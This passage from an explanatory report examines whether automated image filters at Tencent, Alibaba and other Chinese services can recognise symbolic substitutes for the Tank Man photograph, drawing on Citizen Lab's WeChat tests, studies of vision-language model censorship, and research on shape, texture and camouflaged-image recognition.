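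This example uses three invented features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent: a tank, a wide road, and a row of similar objects. A neural network learns its own features during training, and they are rarely this easy to name. The photograph and its brightened copy have all three features, the duck edit has the road and the row, and the fruit has only the row. Suppose the company first trains its classifier on photographs of the confrontation, with ordinary pictures of streets, queues and shop shelves as the innocent examples. Rows are common in both groups, so training might produce the weights 4, 3 and 0, with b = −4. The photograph then gets a probability of 0.95, the duck edit 0.27 and the fruit 0.02.

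Now the company adds several hundred pictures of rows of ducks, cigarette boxes and fruit to the examples, all labelled as banned. The row is now the best clue, and the new weights might be 2, 2 and 5, with the same b. The photograph gets 0.99, the duck edit 0.95 and the fruit 0.73. The filter now blocks the same fruit picture, using the same formula, because the examples have changed. This is what the weak reading of Lennon Chang's claim describes.

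A shop shelf with a row of apples has the same three features as the banana picture, so it also gets 0.73. Adding more shelves to the innocent examples would lower both probabilities together. To separate the two pictures, the classifier needs a feature that differs between them, such as an odd item at one end of the row, and enough examples of each kind to learn how much weight to give it.

Classifiers can learn quite abstract categories from labelled pictures. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model to find pictures with a pattern that could carry over to other subjects, such as strawberries arranged as a heart. They used 1,300 pictures that people had labelled as having such a pattern and 11,000 labelled as lacking one, and the model agreed with human judgements 93 per cent of the time. Commercial classifiers usually have more concrete categories. Tencent's image-review service, as Citizen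 Lab described it in 2018, had seven categories for terrorism-related images, including knives, fire and public gatherings, and none of the seven would have covered a banana. Unlike an average hash, a classifier of this kind can ignore position. Tencent's service labelled a photograph of knives as knives with 98 per cent confidence, and its mirror image with 99 per cent.

### Embeddings

To measure how close two embeddings are, a filter usually compares the two lists of numbers by cosine similarity:

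cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no obvious individual meaning. In an invented version with three, standing for military vehicles, streets and household objects, the photograph might be (4, 3, 0), the duck edit (1, 3, 1) and the picture of a banana and apples (0, 1, 5). The brightened copy would have almost the same numbers as the photograph and score close to 1. The duck edit scores 13 / (5 × 3.32), or 0.78, mainly because both show a street. The banana and apples score 0.12 against the photograph, but would score 0.98 against an ordinary fruit bowl at (0, 0, 5), so they would be grouped with other pictures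 of fruit.

The stored item can be text instead of a picture, because models such as CLIP and SigLIP put text and images in the same space. *More Than Meets the Eye* (He, 2026) applies the formula above to a phrase and an image. A platform could therefore compare each upload with the words "a man blocking a column of tanks". This would help with toy tanks if the model places them near real ones, but it wouldn't help much with apples.

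Further training can change which pictures the model places close together. Nguyen and colleagues wrote "anonymous captions", which replace the objects in a picture with placeholders. The row of burning matches and the ripening bananas both get the caption "transformation of {subject} over time". They then trained a model to place each image near its anonymous caption, so that images with similar captions end up near one another. A suitable caption for Tank Man might be "one {object} faces a row of four {objects}". If this sort of training turned the third number into a measure of that arrangement, and moved the photograph to (1, 0, 5) and the fruit to (0, 1, 5), their similarity would be 25/26, or 0.96. These numbers are invented too, and it would take experiments to find out whether real models come close to them. The arithmetic shows only that cosine similarity can measure either surface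 or relational similarity, depending on the model that supplies the numbers.

### One item facing four

The idea behind the anonymous captions is much older than the software. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) set out to explain how people understand analogies such as "an electric battery is like a reservoir". Counting shared properties doesn't explain it, because batteries and reservoirs differ in size, shape and substance. The analogy works because both store and release energy. In her arithmetic example, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

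Her theory describes a situation as a set of objects and statements about them. A statement about one object, such as LARGE(x), is an attribute, and a statement about two or more, such as COLLIDE(x, y), is a relation. To draw an analogy, a person pairs each object in one situation with an object in the other, discards the attributes and tries to keep the relations. For example, somebody who says that an atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. They keep the relation that the planet goes round the sun and discard the attribute that the sun is yellow.

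Both pictures fit the description "one item faces a row of four alike items":

| | Photograph | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | m, t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ | b, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄ |
| Attributes | MAN(m), TANK(t₁) … TANK(t₄) | BANANA(b), APPLE(a₁) … APPLE(a₄) |
| Relations | ALIKE(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) | ALIKE(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) |
| | IN A ROW(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄) | IN A ROW(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄) |
| | FACES(m, t₁) | FACES(b, a₁) |

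When m is paired with b and each tank with an apple, all three relations match but none of the attributes do. In Gentner's terms, the fruit is an analogy. She uses "literal similarity" for two things that share many attributes as well as many relations, and she treats the difference between analogy and literal similarity as a matter of degree. The duck edit lies between the two, since it keeps the man and the street. The scarf on the floor is what she calls a mere appearance match. A candle shares neither attributes nor relations with the photograph. Such pairs count as anomalies in her scheme because it doesn't cover symbols that refer to something by custom.

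Once the table exists, a short program could do the matching, but producing the table from pixels is hard. Gentner's descriptions are meant to capture how people think about a situation, including what they add to it themselves. A banana has no front, so it can't literally face anything. FACES(b, a₁) belongs in the table only because somebody who knows the photograph reads the gap between the banana and the apples as a standoff. Another viewer might record five pieces of fruit in a row, which would match the photograph much less closely.

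Gentner also argues that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially where one causes another, over isolated facts. Her example compares heat with water in a vessel. The lid's position on top of the vessel suggests little about heat, but the way water flows out of a punctured vessel explains why a house gets cold. In the Tank Man photograph, the corresponding system is that an unarmed man stands in the path of an army column and the column stops. The number and alignment of the tanks are more like the position of the lid. By this standard, the fruit copies the least important relations and leaves out the important one, because apples don't threaten anyone.

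By contrast, the deleted picture of a swan in front of an oncoming truck keeps the danger but not the row. A filter that could recognise something defenceless blocking something powerful would catch the swan but not the fruit. The photograph contains several patterns, and each substitute keeps a different selection of them.

When writing their captions, Nguyen and colleagues also found it hard to tell from one picture which details belonged to the pattern and which were incidental. They therefore collected 532 groups of two to ten pictures that shared a pattern, and wrote one caption for each group. This matters for the strong reading of Chang's claim, because a company with only the photograph can't tell whether the next substitute will keep the number of tanks, the diagonal, the row or the danger. It could see that the row keeps recurring if it had a folder of ducks, toys and cigarette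 boxes.

People also have trouble recognizing symbolic substitutes. Gentner and Markman (1997) argue in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* that people align relations in the same way whether they are judging ordinary similarity or drawing an analogy. But people can align two scenes only if they have both in mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy*, some experiments suggest that seeing something new usually brings to mind a memory with similar surface features, though it adds that later researchers disputed this. If the original finding holds, many users who know the photograph well will scroll past the fruit without thinking of the photograph, then see the likeness at once when a friend points it out.

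### Why the arrangement is not enough

Even a filter that could draw up the table perfectly for every upload would flag a footballer facing a wall of four defenders at a free kick, a goose turning round to four goslings, a driving instructor in front of four identical cars, and a page from a child's workbook on 1 + 4 = 5. Each has one item facing a row of four similar items. Some Lego versions of the scene have three tanks, so the filter would also have to accept "one item facing several", which fits even more innocent pictures. The number of false alarms would depend on how common such pictures are, but the problem would remain even if they were rare.

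Two people could post exactly the same photograph of a banana and four apples, one to advertise a greengrocer's delivery and the other to remember the dead of 1989. A filter that applies a fixed rule to pixels alone must give both pictures the same result, however well it recognizes objects, because the inputs are identical. The second picture refers to Tank Man because of what the person who posted it meant and what the audience knows, neither of which is in the image. The arrangement of fruit alone is compatible with the banned meaning and with any number of others.

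The objection doesn't apply equally to every substitute. The duck edit contains part of the actual photograph, and hardly anyone would produce it by accident. A Lego man in front of Lego tanks also has few innocent explanations. For the abstract analogues, almost all the evidence of meaning lies outside the picture. The fruit is arranged like the man and tanks in the photograph, but the resemblance is so slight that a viewer also needs to know the convention that a row of anything may stand for a row of tanks in early June. The arrangement can still raise suspicion, and a censor willing to block innocent pictures of fruit may decide that suspicion is enough.

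### What a vision-language model can add

A vision-language model lets the platform state its rule in a sentence. In place of several hundred labelled pictures, an employee could write "flag any picture in which one object faces a row of similar objects" and rewrite it the next morning when users switch to swans. To get a number out of the model, the platform can ask a yes-or-no question and compare the scores ℓ that the model gives to the two answers, as He does in measuring how models interpret idioms:

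p = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no))

This equals σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), the same function as in the classifier, but these scores draw on the general knowledge that a language model has learned from text. Nguyen and colleagues contrast an ordinary image encoder, which can detect a mother hugging a child, with a model that can connect the picture to parental care.

The wording of the question changes what a positive answer means. With the rule about rows, a person has already worked out how substitutes resemble the photograph, and the model only checks whether a picture fits the description. If the platform instead asks whether the picture alludes to a banned event, the model itself has to connect the fruit with the photograph and judge that reading more likely than an ordinary picture of food. Only the second question tests the inference that the strong reading of Chang's claim requires. Even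 then, the model may answer correctly by drawing on articles about earlier substitutes. A picture can also contain several relational patterns at once, and Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open problem to tell a model in words which one the user means.

The greatest gain may come from giving the model the caption and date along with the image. With invented scores of 1 for yes and 2 for no, the fruit alone gets a 0.27 probability of yes. If adding the caption "thirty-seven years already" and the date 4 June 2026 changed the scores to 3 and 1, the probability would rise to 0.88. The model can now distinguish the greengrocer from the mourner because their inputs differ. If both post the fruit on 4 June with no caption, the inputs are the same again, and the platform would need something else, such as each account's earlier posts, to tell them apart.

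## Outside tests of deployed systems

Tencent and ByteDance don't publish the rules, examples or thresholds behind their filters, so outsiders have to infer them from what the platforms block. A researcher takes a picture that a platform already removes, changes one thing about it and uploads the changed copy. The filter probably depends on the feature that was changed if the copy stays up, and probably doesn't if the platform removes it.

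Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, checks whether a filter gives the same verdict on two pictures that should be treated alike. The tester doesn't need to know which verdict is right. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) proposes a metamorphic testing framework for content moderation software.

Some Chinese apps keep their banned words on the user's device, where researchers can extract the whole list, but WeChat checks content on Tencent's servers. *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata) explains that a tester learns from each upload only whether WeChat blocked the image. An archive of deleted posts such as Weiboscope holds far more pictures, but it doesn't let researchers post the same picture twice with one detail changed.

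### WeChat Moments in 2018

The paper by Knockel and his co-authors at Citizen Lab is the academic version of the lab's 2018 study of Moments, the part of WeChat where users post pictures for their friends. WeChat hid censored images only from accounts registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers and gave the person posting no sign of it, so the researchers needed two accounts. They posted each image from an account with a foreign number, waited 60 seconds, and checked whether the account with a mainland number could see it.

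The 60-second limit was meant to confine the study to automatic filtering. WeChat usually took 5 to 30 seconds to hide an image that contained banned text, and no more than 10 seconds for one without text. A human reviewer would rarely be that fast. But the limit also excluded slow software, so if Tencent had a second system that checked the day's pictures at night, this test would have missed it.

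The text filter used a list of keyword combinations and blocked an image only if the image contained every part of a combination. In April 2018 the researchers made images of 876 combinations that WeChat had recently blocked in typed group chats, and 309 of them triggered the filter. Combinations about events triggered it at a much higher rate, 14 out of 17, and most of those concerned the 1989 protests.

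WeChat's filtering of images without text was harder to explain. Citizen Lab first took the sample pictures Tencent used to advertise its commercial classifier for terrorism-related images and uploaded them to Moments. WeChat blocked none of them, so it evidently wasn't using that product to remove such pictures from Moments, though it could have had a different classifier for political images.

To test whether WeChat was using any image classifier, the researchers took 15 political images that it was blocking and flipped them left to right. Software that recognised the subject of an image should have blocked both versions, since a mirrored portrait of Liu Xiaobo, the dissident and Nobel laureate who had died the year before, still shows him. Tencent's classifier had given the company's sample pictures the same labels after mirroring. WeChat let all 15 mirrored images through.

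Citizen Lab concluded that WeChat was comparing each upload with a blocklist of particular images. It ruled out a filter that blocks images for belonging to a category, such as "pictures of Liu Xiaobo". WeChat could still have used a neural network to fingerprint the images or compare them.

The mirrored images suggest that Tencent was not running a political classifier alongside the blocklist, although there were only fifteen of them and the researchers picked images that WeChat already blocked. These images should have been among the easiest for such a classifier to detect, and it would have had to miss all of them. A classifier for another subject could have gone unnoticed, because Knockel and colleagues studied only political images. They note that many companies use machine learning to find pornography.

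They also suggest why a company might prefer a blocklist for politics. It is difficult to train a classifier for "images that may get us into trouble with the government" because the category is vague and its contents keep changing. With a blocklist, an employee can ban a picture as soon as it starts to spread or an official complains. The argument about training was stronger in 2018, before platforms could use vision-language models.

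### What the altered copies revealed

The filter tolerated large changes in brightness and colour. WeChat still blocked images after the researchers made them much brighter, and it blocked 11 of the 15 as colour negatives. It also blocked a Tank Man photograph in which only the left half was a negative. That picture's pixel brightnesses had a correlation of −0.02 with the original's, about what two unrelated pictures would have. The average hash from the worked example would have missed this picture, because turning the left half into a negative flips eight of the hash's 16 bits.

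When the researchers reduced the 15 images to pure black and white, with no greys, WeChat still blocked 13 of them. Blurring images affected blocking much more than brightening them did. Both results suggest that the filter relied heavily on edges, the lines where light areas meet dark ones, rather than on brightness. Which side of an edge was darker may also have mattered, since WeChat blocked only four of those 13 black-and-white images after the researchers swapped black and white.

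WeChat's filter could also find a banned picture moved elsewhere on a blank background. When copies of the picture filled the background instead, WeChat eventually stopped blocking it. Citizen Lab took this as a sign that the filter compared whole images and didn't search an upload for a banned part.

In an edited copy, a filter that searched for matching parts might find the untouched road and lamp posts around the giant ducks. A filter that compares whole images must also include the ducks, whose edges are very different from a tank's. Citizen Lab did not test the duck edit, so we don't know whether WeChat would have caught it when it was new.

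The results are much clearer for restaged scenes. WeChat failed to match a mirrored photograph, even though it showed the same people and objects as the original in the same arrangement, only reversed. A Lego version has different objects, different edges and usually a different camera angle, so the 2018 filter could hardly have matched it to the photograph. A banana and four apples would have been even harder to match. The filter could have blocked either picture only if Tencent had blocklisted that picture or one very like it.

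One of the 15 images was already a conventional symbol: an empty chair, which stands for Liu Xiaobo because the Nobel committee kept a chair for him at the 2010 prize ceremony. WeChat blocked the image but let through a mirrored version and a black-and-white version, the latter possibly because the conversion had erased the stripes on the chair. Both altered images still showed an empty chair, so Tencent's software was matching one banned picture of the symbol rather than detecting the symbol itself.

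A blocklist that includes altered copies of a picture can lead testers to overestimate a filter. The researchers added blank space above and below five wide images, so that the original picture took up less of the whole. WeChat stopped blocking four of them but continued to block the Tank Man photograph. The filter may have tolerated some change of scale. But many versions of the photograph with borders were already online, and Citizen Lab suggests that Tencent may have put some of them on the blocklist. If so, the filter may have matched one of those versions instead of recognizing the original at a smaller scale.

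Nobody outside Tencent knows exactly how the filter made its fingerprints. Citizen Lab compared its results with a Chinese patent that Tencent filed in 2008 and a 2016 document by the chip maker Intel. The patent describes detecting edges and then hashing a summary of them. The Intel document describes how the company helped speed up Tencent's image filter. From its code samples, the researchers inferred that the filter divided each image into nine rectangles and counted the pixels in each rectangle that fell into each of four brightness bands, producing a fingerprint of 36 numbers.

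They tested this by turning the contents of each rectangle upside down without moving the rectangle. This should have left the counts, and so the fingerprint, unchanged, but WeChat did not block the altered image. Either the researchers had misread the code samples or Tencent had replaced the method in the two years since. If Tencent changes its filter that often, the 2018 results are a poor guide to what WeChat runs in 2026.

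### WeChat's chats in 2019

WeChat has to deliver chat pictures almost at once, but the checks it used on Moments could take several seconds. Citizen Lab found in its 2019 study that Tencent solved this problem by first computing a cryptographic hash (MD5) of each picture file on the server and looking it up in an index of known sensitive files. WeChat blocked the picture if its hash was in the index. Otherwise, it delivered the picture and queued it for the slower text and visual checks. If the picture failed those checks, WeChat added its hash to the index.

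The researchers worked this out by sending a banned picture in a file that WeChat had not seen before. The picture reached the other person the first time, but not when the researchers sent the same file again seconds later.

Citizen Lab's researchers confirmed that the hash was MD5 by using a known weakness in it, which lets someone with enough computing power make two different files with the same hash. They gave the same hash to a picture in memory of Liu Xiaobo and Citizen Lab's own logo, which took about five hours on a rented computer. They then sent the memorial picture, followed by the logo. WeChat blocked the logo, which it wouldn't normally have done, although the two pictures had only their hash in common.

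A filter can therefore block a picture for a reason unrelated to what it shows. The logo is an artificial case, since two ordinary files almost never share an MD5 hash. But someone who saw only that WeChat had blocked the logo might well have concluded that Tencent was censoring Citizen Lab.

Hashes usually stayed in the index for a long time. The researchers made 33 slightly different copies of each of six images, including the Tank Man photograph, and put them all in the index. Over the following month they tested each copy once, using a different copy of each image every day. WeChat still blocked 187 of the 198 copies. Ten of the 11 it let through were copies of the same image, a picture about censorship in Hong Kong.

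On 30 May 2019, five days before the thirtieth anniversary of the massacre, Citizen Lab found that WeChat still blocked one file of the Tank Man photograph in chats between two people but no longer blocked new files of the same picture. Tencent had apparently taken the photograph off the blocklist for those chats but left the old hash in the index, so the old file stayed blocked. Citizen Lab doesn't explain why the company would have done so at the most sensitive time of the year. If WeChat failed to block a substitute, that is weak evidence that the software can't detect it, because the same chat service was letting through new copies of the photograph itself.

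Testing the system also changed it, because the researchers' uploads added hashes to the index. This had misled Citizen Lab in its earlier tests, around Liu's death in July 2017, which suggested that WeChat blocked far fewer images in group chats than on Moments. The researchers had sent many of the images to group chats only once, which was enough to add them to the index but not to see them blocked. When they repeated the comparison without this error, 111 images were still banned somewhere on WeChat. It blocked 107 of these both in group chats and on Moments, but only 36 in chats between two people.

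Anyone who tests a filter with a picture of a row of fruit would face this problem too, because the picture may arrive before the slower checks have finished or started. The tester would have to send it at least twice, and do the same with a picture of the fruit in a bowl.

### The 220 blocked images

Citizen Lab also wanted to know what was on the blocklist, but WeChat kept banning its test accounts as suspected spam, so the researchers turned to Qzone, a blogging platform also owned by Tencent that used the same two kinds of filter. They collected every image from the public WeChat articles that the monitoring project WeChatscope had recorded as deleted between October 2018 and April 2019. A program uploaded the images to Qzone five at a time, checked each batch after 60 seconds, and found that Qzone had replaced 220 images with a placeholder.

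To see how far this applied to WeChat, the researchers tested a random sample of 30 of the 220 images. Qzone still blocked 29 of them. Of those 29, WeChat blocked 24 on Moments, and 27 on Moments or in group chats. The two platforms' blocklists were therefore very similar, though perhaps not identical.

Eight of the 220 images were duplicates. Of the other 212, 75 were about the Chinese government and 60 were about particular events, mostly recent ones. Twenty-four images were about a scandal over missing court papers, and nearly all of these were photocopies of the same letter. One image was about the Tiananmen protests. The articles dated from October to April, so the sample missed the weeks before 4 June, when people post most of the substitutes.

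Some of the images did not seem political. One showed the primatologist Jane Goodall with an infant chimpanzee. Another was a presentation slide summarizing popular views on the trade war between China and the United States. In many of the censored articles, every image was on the blocklist, including ones that seemed harmless. Citizen Lab suspects that Tencent took many of its banned images from articles the company considered sensitive, but could not tell whether such images make up a large part of the blocklist.

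If this is right, an ordinary photograph of fruit could get onto the blocklist only because it illustrated a banned article. Anyone who posted it afterwards would see it disappear and might conclude that the software had recognised a row of tanks. The Goodall photograph is a useful warning because no one has found a good explanation for it, although one could invent several.

### Chinese models on two hosts

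These studies describe what Tencent's software did seven or eight years ago. Ryan and colleagues published a much more recent test in December 2025, but they tested models that answer questions about images, not a social media platform's filters. They chose 12 subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, including the Tiananmen massacre, Tibetan independence, Falun Gong and the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, and collected 160 images of them, plus 40 for three control groups. The study's summary describes all 200 images as likely to trigger censorship, but the appendix shows that the researchers picked the 40 controls because they expected them not to.

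The researchers showed the images to Qwen from Alibaba, Ernie from Baidu, GLM from Zhipu AI and a small model from DeepSeek, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison. They tested Qwen and GLM on two hosts each, the developer's own service and an American company that runs models on its servers for others to use, which made eight configurations in total. They gave each configuration every image with the same request to describe its likely context and meaning, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They did this three times, which gave 14,400 responses.

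The choice of host made a great difference, as these response rates show.

| Model and host | Sensitive images | Control images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Alibaba Cloud | under 30% answered | 85% answered in the group with mostly foreign protests |
| Qwen, American host | 98% in English, 80% in Simplified and 65% in Traditional Chinese | all answered |
| GLM, Zhipu's own service | none on party leaders or Uyghur protests, under 30% on five other subjects | many refused |
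| GLM, American host | almost all answered | almost all answered |

Comparing hosts helps to locate the censorship. Alibaba's service usually returned an error message that the input or output data "may contain inappropriate content", which suggests separate filters around the model. The American host would not have those filters, but Qwen still refused many requests in Chinese there, almost always with text the model generated. Ryan and colleagues therefore think that some of the censorship may be in the model itself.

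The filters on both developers' services treated the 12 subjects differently. They refused nearly every image of the Tiananmen massacre, Tibetan independence and the repression of the Uyghurs, but let through many more images of Covid-19 and the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a famine around 1960.

The result most relevant to substitutes comes from the control group of 20 images of foreign protests, including Black Lives Matter demonstrations in the United States and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020. China has no obvious reason to ban these images. Qwen answered all the requests about them on the American host but only 85 per cent through Alibaba Cloud. Ryan and colleagues infer that Alibaba's filters may treat protest as sensitive wherever it takes place.

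If so, the software has generalised. Nobody is likely to have put a photograph of Indian farmers on a blocklist of Chinese political images, so a filter that stops one must be responding to something the photograph shares with banned pictures. By contrast, WeChat's 2018 filter couldn't match a banned picture to its own mirror image.

But protests look alike, with crowds, placards, flags and often lines of police, so a classifier can learn to recognise them by appearance. A row of apples has none of these features, so a filter could recognise every protest and still not connect the apples to a photograph of tanks.

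The sample is also small. Twenty images, each tried three times in each of three languages, make 180 requests, and 15 per cent of those is 27. Three images that the service refused every time would be enough to produce that figure. Those images might have had a slogan or a burning car in common.

The filter may not have recognised a protest from the pixels. Alibaba's error messages refer to the output as well as the input, so in some cases the model may have started to describe the demonstration and a second filter may have stopped the answer because of a word in it. That filter could be as simple as a list of banned words. Ryan and colleagues don't say which message appeared for the control images. If the output filter was responsible, a picture of fruit would be blocked only if the model mentioned tanks or Tiananmen in its answer.

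Ryan and colleagues did not design their test to find out whether models recognise substitutes. They describe their 20 Tiananmen images as showing student activism, public dissent, the government's response and remembrance abroad, and they mention no ducks, toys or fruit. They also left out images that did not clearly convey their subject, which would probably have excluded an abstract analogue.

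However, at least one of the 160 sensitive images contains a stand-in. The image, a well-known meme, sets a photograph of Xi Jinping walking with Carrie Lam, then the leader of Hong Kong, beside a drawing of Winnie the Pooh walking with Piglet. Chinese internet users have long used Pooh to refer to Xi. Gemini explained this when asked in Simplified Chinese, and added that the image mocked Lam as Xi's obedient follower. Ernie described two formally dressed adults next to two cartoon characters, and suggested that the picture contrasted the adult world with childhood.

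Gemini's answer is good, but the task was much easier than recognising a new substitute, because the source image and the stand-in appear side by side and many online articles explain the joke. Ernie may have failed to make the connection, or Baidu may have trained it to avoid the subject. Ernie also described a portrait of the former president Hu Jintao as a man in formal clothes, but so did GPT-5, which Ryan and colleagues attribute to caution about privacy. An evasive answer about a picture therefore doesn't show that a model failed to recognise it.

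A chatbot's refusal is also very different from a platform's decision to delete a post. Developers restrict what their models say about a subject in whatever form it comes up. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* asked nine models 145 politically sensitive, text-only questions. The Chinese models refused 30 to 60 per cent of them and the Western ones no more than 3 per cent. A high refusal rate for pictures of Tiananmen may therefore reflect the same rules about the subject, once a model or filter has identified it.

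Mistakes also have different consequences. When Alibaba's service refuses to describe a foreign demonstration, one user gets no answer and can ask about something else. If Douyin mistakenly deleted 15 per cent of its videos of foreign protests, it would lose news reports that Chinese state media wanted people to see. A company may therefore accept a much cruder filter on a chatbot than on its main platform. Alibaba's results can't be applied to Douyin, which has a different owner and may use different software.

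## Experiments on recognising shape and arrangement

Outsiders who test WeChat or Alibaba can see what the filters block, but not which features the software has learned to detect. In a laboratory, researchers can draw pictures that keep a shape or an arrangement and change everything else, then record how a model responds. These pictures contain cats, seashells and coloured squares rather than tanks, but the experiments are relevant to symbolic substitutes because they show how much of a scene a model can recognise once the original objects are gone.

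### Shape against texture

In 2018 the usual tool for recognising objects in photographs was the convolutional neural network, which combines small patches of an image into larger features. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these networks recognised objects by their outlines, as people do and as many researchers believed the networks did. When shown an image of a cat's shape covered in elephant skin, a widely used network called ResNet-50 gave its highest score, 64 per cent, to "Indian elephant".

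They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four networks. Each person saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a patch of visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The instructions said there was no right or wrong answer. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks chose the texture 57.1 per cent (AlexNet), 68.8 per cent (GoogLeNet), 77.9 per cent (ResNet-50) and 82.8 per cent (VGG-16) of the time. These shares leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because the automatic method made many pictures hard to recognise for both people and networks.

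A filter built on such a network would have had trouble with a restaged scene, because a Lego tank has the shape of a tank but the surface of plastic bricks. Rows of objects could also cause trouble, because some of the textures in the experiment were pictures of one object repeated many times, such as a mass of bottles, which people also tend to see as a surface rather than as separate things. A crate of apples has enough repetition for this to happen, though four apples are probably too few.

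The bias came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. After training on the repainted pictures, the same ResNet-50 classified by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent. It became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but a network trained on both sets, and then again on the ordinary one, was slightly more accurate on them than the original. A company that wanted its filter to detect toy tanks could have trained it the same way.

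Another of their results shows why a good score on a standard test is little evidence that a network recognises arrangement. They used a network that can only examine patches of nine by nine pixels, far too small to contain a row of objects. The right category was among its five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted ones, even after it had been trained on them.

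### Shapes made from a scene

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Hemmat, Davies and colleagues made pictures that show a shape without the object itself. They gave an image generator a black-and-white silhouette and a description of a scene, and it produced a forest, a cloudy sky or a medieval village whose parts together form the silhouette. The parts are ordinary pieces of the scene, and only their placement makes the shape. The pictures are in three sets, with 6,864 containing the shapes of everyday objects and animals, 5,577 containing company logos and 20,064 containing icons.

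Sixty people labelled samples of the pictures and were right 95.6 to 97.2 per cent of the time, depending on the set. They had seen solved examples first, and Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the models. Even so, the models did far worse. Most of the 14 vision-language models named the hidden shape in only 10 to 30 per cent of the pictures, and nearly all of them were better at naming the scene. GPT-4o did best on all three sets, but Hemmat and colleagues put even the best models below 40 per cent. Unfamiliar shapes don't explain the low scores, because the researchers used only silhouettes that a model could name when shown them alone.

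Showing the models a few solved examples barely helped. Hemmat and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on CLIP's embeddings of pictures from five kinds of scene and tested them on six other kinds. The best classifier reached 22.36 per cent accuracy, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing among 16 classes. CLIP's embeddings therefore hold some information about the hidden shape, but far too little for a filter to rely on.

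*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also tested a different kind of training, which imitates the way human vision develops. On the same kind of picture, the resulting models answered with the scene instead of the shape about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for other models. They also grouped the pictures by shape, while CLIP mostly grouped them by scene.

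### Harmful words in a picture

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents hidden shapes as a problem for moderators. Its benchmark, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 posts, each pairing a sentence that lacks one word with a picture that supplies it. The sentence and picture are harmful only in combination. In "object-formed" pictures, objects such as seashells or leaves spell out the word. In "compositional" pictures, the word appears only when a viewer takes in the whole scene. A woman's hair, for example, might form a "d". The last group of pictures hides the word in slight changes of brightness.

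The researchers tested 12 models and asked four people to look for the words in 300 posts each. They also trained two models further on 500 posts of each type, changing only the part that processes images. The table gives the percentage of hidden words that people and two of the models identified.

| How the picture forms the word | People looking for it | ChatGPT-4o | Qwen2.5VL-7B before training | Qwen2.5VL-7B after training |
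|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects spell it out | 97.0 | 90.6 | 70.4 | 97.8 |
| The whole scene forms it | 95.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 89.3 |
| Brightness changes form it | 98.3 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 76.4 |

No model recognised more than 2.1 per cent of the words formed by a whole scene, although several read every word in plain black type. But most of the models were good at reading words made of seashells, which depends on where the objects lie rather than what they are. These models could therefore recognise an arrangement that stood out from its background and formed familiar letters.

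A banana and four apples on a white table also stand out, since nobody has camouflaged them. A model that misses a word in a beach scene may still easily see five pieces of fruit in a line. The low scores better indicate how a model would handle a cloud shaped like a man and some tanks. But unlike the seashells, the fruit doesn't spell anything. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models matched identical shapes much worse than people did, and struggled with abstract shapes that belong to no familiar class. An arrangement such as "one thing at the end of a row" is more like one of those abstract shapes than like the word in shells.

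The results of training on CamHarmTI give more support to the weak reading of Lennon Chang's claim, which is that a filter learned the pattern from labelled substitutes. After training on fifteen hundred examples, Qwen went from almost complete failure to recognising nearly nine words in ten. Neither showing larger models three solved examples nor using a larger language component helped much, which suggests that the weakness lay in how the models processed the image. But the test pictures used the same three methods as the training pictures, so Qwen's improvement doesn't show that it would recognise a fourth. Every post in the benchmark is harmful, so its scores don't measure false alarms.

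Just shrinking the pictures helped some models read the words, much as stepping back may help a person see a hidden shape. Chen and Soydaner (2026) built a filter around this idea in *Now You See the Hate*. It makes seven versions of an upload, including one with higher contrast, one reduced to edges and one heavily blurred. It then compares them with the same seven versions of every slur and symbol in a library, and a trained component selects which versions to rely on for that picture.

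This filter reached 93.2 per cent balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on hateful pictures and on innocent ones that hide only a digit. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A version that used only the original view reached 79.5 per cent. In earlier research on the same benchmark, six moderation classifiers scored at most 20.9 to 24.5 per cent, and nine vision-language models scored no more than 10.2 per cent even with a prompt that mentioned illusions. Those earlier figures don't use balanced accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the filter's.

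The method still relies on matching, although it is much more flexible than a hash. Staff can add a symbol to the library without retraining the filter, but somebody has to know about the symbol first. If the library held the outline of the Tank Man photograph, the filter might detect that outline in a bank of clouds. It probably would not detect a substitute made from a banana and some apples on a table, because the fruit has different outlines.

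### Number, order and position

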